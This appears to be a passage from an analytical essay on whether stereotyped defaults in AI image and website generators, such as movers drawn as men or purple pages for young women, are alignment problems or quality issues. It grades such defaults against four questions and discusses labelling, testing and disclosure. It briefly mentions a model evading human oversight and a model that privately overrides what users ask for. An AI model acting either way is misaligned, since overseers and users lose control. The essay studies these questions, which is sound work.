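Defenders can also say that the pictures aren't deceptive. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. Drawing an imaginary mover doesn't fit that definition. Their honesty rules also apply only to sincere assertions, and a picture made on request is more like a story than a statement about the workforce.

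This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but pictures can mislead without any attempt to deceive. Glickman and Sharot's pictures of financial managers influenced participants who knew that AI had made them. Generative UI tools also produce statements about their designs. If a tool's explanation presents its usual minimalist page as a Japanese preference, that explanation is false even if the page is usable.

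Better prompts alone would hardly change what other people see, though some also claim that better prompts or products can fix the problem. Suppose a model draws only men by default, and 10% of users ask for a woman. Then 90% of all the pictures still show men if the model always complies, and 95% do if it complies half the time.

Changes to the product reach every user but can have side effects, such as Claude's drift to the Space Grotesk typeface. The way developers fix a fault doesn't determine what kind of fault it is, because they also use instructions and filters against behaviour that everyone would call misaligned.

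The most serious worry about a wider label is that "alignment problem" would no longer indicate how much concern a problem warrants. Askell and Carlsmith put not undermining human oversight of AI first among Claude's priorities. The wider label would cover both a model that evades this oversight and one that overuses indigo.

However, "alignment" was already a broad term. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which aims for the correct or best set of values across a society or the whole world. Most stereotyped pictures would meet the minimalist standard but could fail the maximalist one. Doctors can use "disease" for both colds and cancer only because they also say how serious a case is. People who apply "alignment" to defaults also need to say how serious the problem is.

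People can also disagree about what counts as a matter of style. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new Model Spec drops most style rules, with cuts to sections that had asked models to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a stylistic preference. Similarly, a purple header on a generated website is a matter of style, but a tool that gives purple headers only to women is treating users differently by gender.

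### Are unrequested details hallucinations?

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, suggest a different label. They argue that tests of prompt match set only a lower bound, because they check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. An upper bound would also limit what the model adds. They call unrequested additions hallucinations and divide them into three types:

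- Object hallucinations are extra things, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or a rider on "a horse".
- Relation hallucinations are extra connections, as when "a man and a dog" becomes a man walking a dog on a leash.
- Attribute hallucinations are extra properties, such as the male gender and white coat of "a doctor", or the white tiers of "a wedding cake".

Under their formal rule for attributes, if a prompt names an object without describing it, any attribute in the picture that the prompt doesn't imply counts as a hallucination.

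Suppose two models each draw 100 pictures of "a doctor". One model draws 100 men, and the other draws 50 men and 50 women. The prompt doesn't imply either gender, so all 200 pictures contain a hallucinated gender, and both models have a hallucination rate of 100%. Drawing a person of ambiguous gender wouldn't help, because the prompt doesn't imply an androgynous appearance either. A model could hide the doctor's face and body behind a screen or in shadow, but the screen or shadow would also be an addition. To add nothing, it would have to leave out the doctor, and the picture would no longer match the prompt.

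Kasaei and Rohban's examples suggest a better rule. They write that "a doctor" may "consistently" produce a man and that a wedding cake may "always" be white. Consistency is a property of a set of pictures, so a rule based on it could tell the two models apart. But that rule would measure default rates, and auditors would still have to decide how much consistency is too much. For the doctor's gender, that decision again requires a reference distribution.

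The proposal works better for things a picture can leave out. A horse doesn't need a rider, and a bowl of apples doesn't need oranges, so a model could reach a meaningful score of zero. A literal reading of the rule would still count the table under the bowl.

The term "hallucination" may also cause confusion, because many people understand it as a false statement, and a picture of an imaginary doctor doesn't state anything false about a real one. Kasaei and Rohban define it more broadly, as any content that comes from a model's prior associations and not from its input. They also distinguish hallucinations from "alignment errors", by which they mean failures to match the prompt. Calling a default a hallucination therefore doesn't settle whether it conflicts with anyone's intentions or values.

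### Grading defaults with four questions

A graded approach avoids a single verdict on all defaults. It asks four questions about each one:

- Does the default resist instruction?
- Would the people affected object?
- Can the user notice it?
- Does it add up across users?

The answers for four examples look quite different:

| Default | Resists instruction? | Would people object? | Can the user notice? | Adds up? |
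|---|---|---|---|---|
| An indigo button | Probably very little | Hardly anyone | The colour, but not how common it is | Yes, websites look more alike |
| A man for every mover | Yes, in Qwen-Image | Probably many people | Easily after asking for a woman, but hardly otherwise | Yes, women disappear from pictures of the job |
| A pink or purple website for a young woman | Unknown, but probably little | Some would, and others would like it | The colour, but not the reason for it | Yes, women and men get different designs |
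| A rewritten prompt full of national emblems | Partly, because users usually can't turn rewriting off | Probably many residents | Usually not | Yes, the same emblems recur across subjects |

Many of these answers are judgements, because no study has put all four questions to the same default.

The indigo button is mostly a quality issue. The owner can see it and ask for another colour, and no group has reason to feel misrepresented. The main drawback is that many websites look alike, which may matter to designers and shop owners but doesn't wrong anyone in particular.

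The male mover is the strongest candidate for an alignment problem. When a user asks for a woman and Qwen-Image draws a man, it fails both the user and the people it leaves out. This is true whether or not the model had the skill to draw a woman mover, although the developer needs to know the cause to repair the model.

Resistance to instruction isn't enough to make a default an alignment problem. Some image models draw clocks at 10:10 as persistently as they draw movers as men, even when the prompt asks for something else. But no group of people has a stake in what time a clock shows. The failure is serious for someone illustrating a lesson on telling the time, but it is still most naturally a quality issue.

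The website is harder to classify because the user is also the person affected. If DeepSeek gives Emily, aged 24, a purple page, she can see the colour, but she would have to compare her page with a man's to find out that her name or age influenced it. Mowshowitz summarises the new Model Spec as asking models to use what they know about a user without overgeneralising from it. Choosing purple because of a first name looks like overgeneralising. The same page would be good service if Emily had mentioned in an earlier conversation that she loved purple, so the page alone can't show whether the model overgeneralised.

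A culturally marked rewrite isn't necessarily a fault either. The Finnish snow that Urman and colleagues found is a problem because it turns up in prompts about unrelated subjects, in text the user can't see. A company could show users the rewritten prompt without changing either model. Users could then notice the snow and remove it, although this wouldn't stop the stereotyping.

One of the four questions, whether a default's effects add up across many users, doesn't help to rank these examples, because the answer is "yes" in every row of the table. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and they mention the homogenisation of views as a risk. But the number of people affected is only one of the factors they list for weighing harms, along with how likely and severe the harm is and whether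 it is reversible. A million indigo buttons do less harm than a much smaller number of pictures that link an ethnic group with terrorism.

Whether people would object is also a difficult test to apply, because somebody would object to almost any picture, including one of a woman mover. Gabriel notes that some preferences about other people are malicious, and that people can get used to unfair treatment and stop expecting better. Counting complaints would give weight to malicious preferences and overlook people who had stopped complaining. A better test would be whether people could still defend their objection after thinking it over and hearing from others, but that is much harder to measure.

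Two people could also agree on every cell of the table but disagree about where quality issues end and alignment problems begin. They would still know what they disagreed about, and the developer could start on the repairs.

### What depends on the label

Whether a stereotyped default is called an alignment problem or a quality issue can influence who tests for it. If it's a quality issue, the developer can leave it to the product team and to customers, who will complain about ugly pages but rarely about an image with no women in it when they didn't ask for any. Calling it an alignment problem strengthens the case for testing before release and for including people from the groups concerned.

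*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests for measuring how well models follow its behaviour document, the Model Spec. A skewed default would fit into these tests if OpenAI regarded it as a departure from the Spec, for example as a lack of care for the people affected. OpenAI would not have this reason to include the default if it regarded it as a matter of taste.

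The company responsible for testing may also not be the one that trained the model. When a website builder adds its own instructions to another company's model, only the builder can easily test the combination.

Disclosure also depends on whether a default is labelled an alignment problem or a quality issue. Askell and Carlsmith promise that Anthropic will be open about how Claude's behaviour differs from the company's intentions, for instance in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic instead wrote about purple gradients and the Inter typeface in a product article, which treats generic pages as a problem for developers' brands and offers better instructions as the remedy. A product article is a sensible place for advice on typefaces, but it would be a poor place to report that a tool chooses colours by gender.

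OpenAI reported gender and race figures for image generation in 2025 but not in 2026, and readers can't tell whether it stopped measuring these defaults or only stopped reporting them.

A product could also disclose its choices to each user. Askell and Carlsmith describe a weak duty to volunteer information that a user would want. This could justify a short note that the prompt didn't specify who the mover was and that the user can change it, but not a list of forty attributes under every picture.

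The label may matter most because it affects who decides what the defaults should be. If defaults are a quality issue, paying customers decide, and a removal firm that wants only men in its advertisements can have them. If they are an alignment problem, other people also have a claim to be heard. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* argues that people need to agree on principles collectively, or some will impose their views on others. Gabriel likewise looks for a fair way to choose principles, because people will keep disagreeing about which moral theory is true.

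Calling a default an alignment problem could give AI companies more power. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models. A company that took responsibility for the social effects of every picture might start to override what its users asked for. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against this, criticising a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants.

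Developers can reduce this risk by changing only what the prompt leaves open and by following explicit requests within their usual safety limits. They still have to choose a target for everyone who just asks for "a mover". Women who do that job will have a say in that choice only if the developer consults them or a public body sets a rule.
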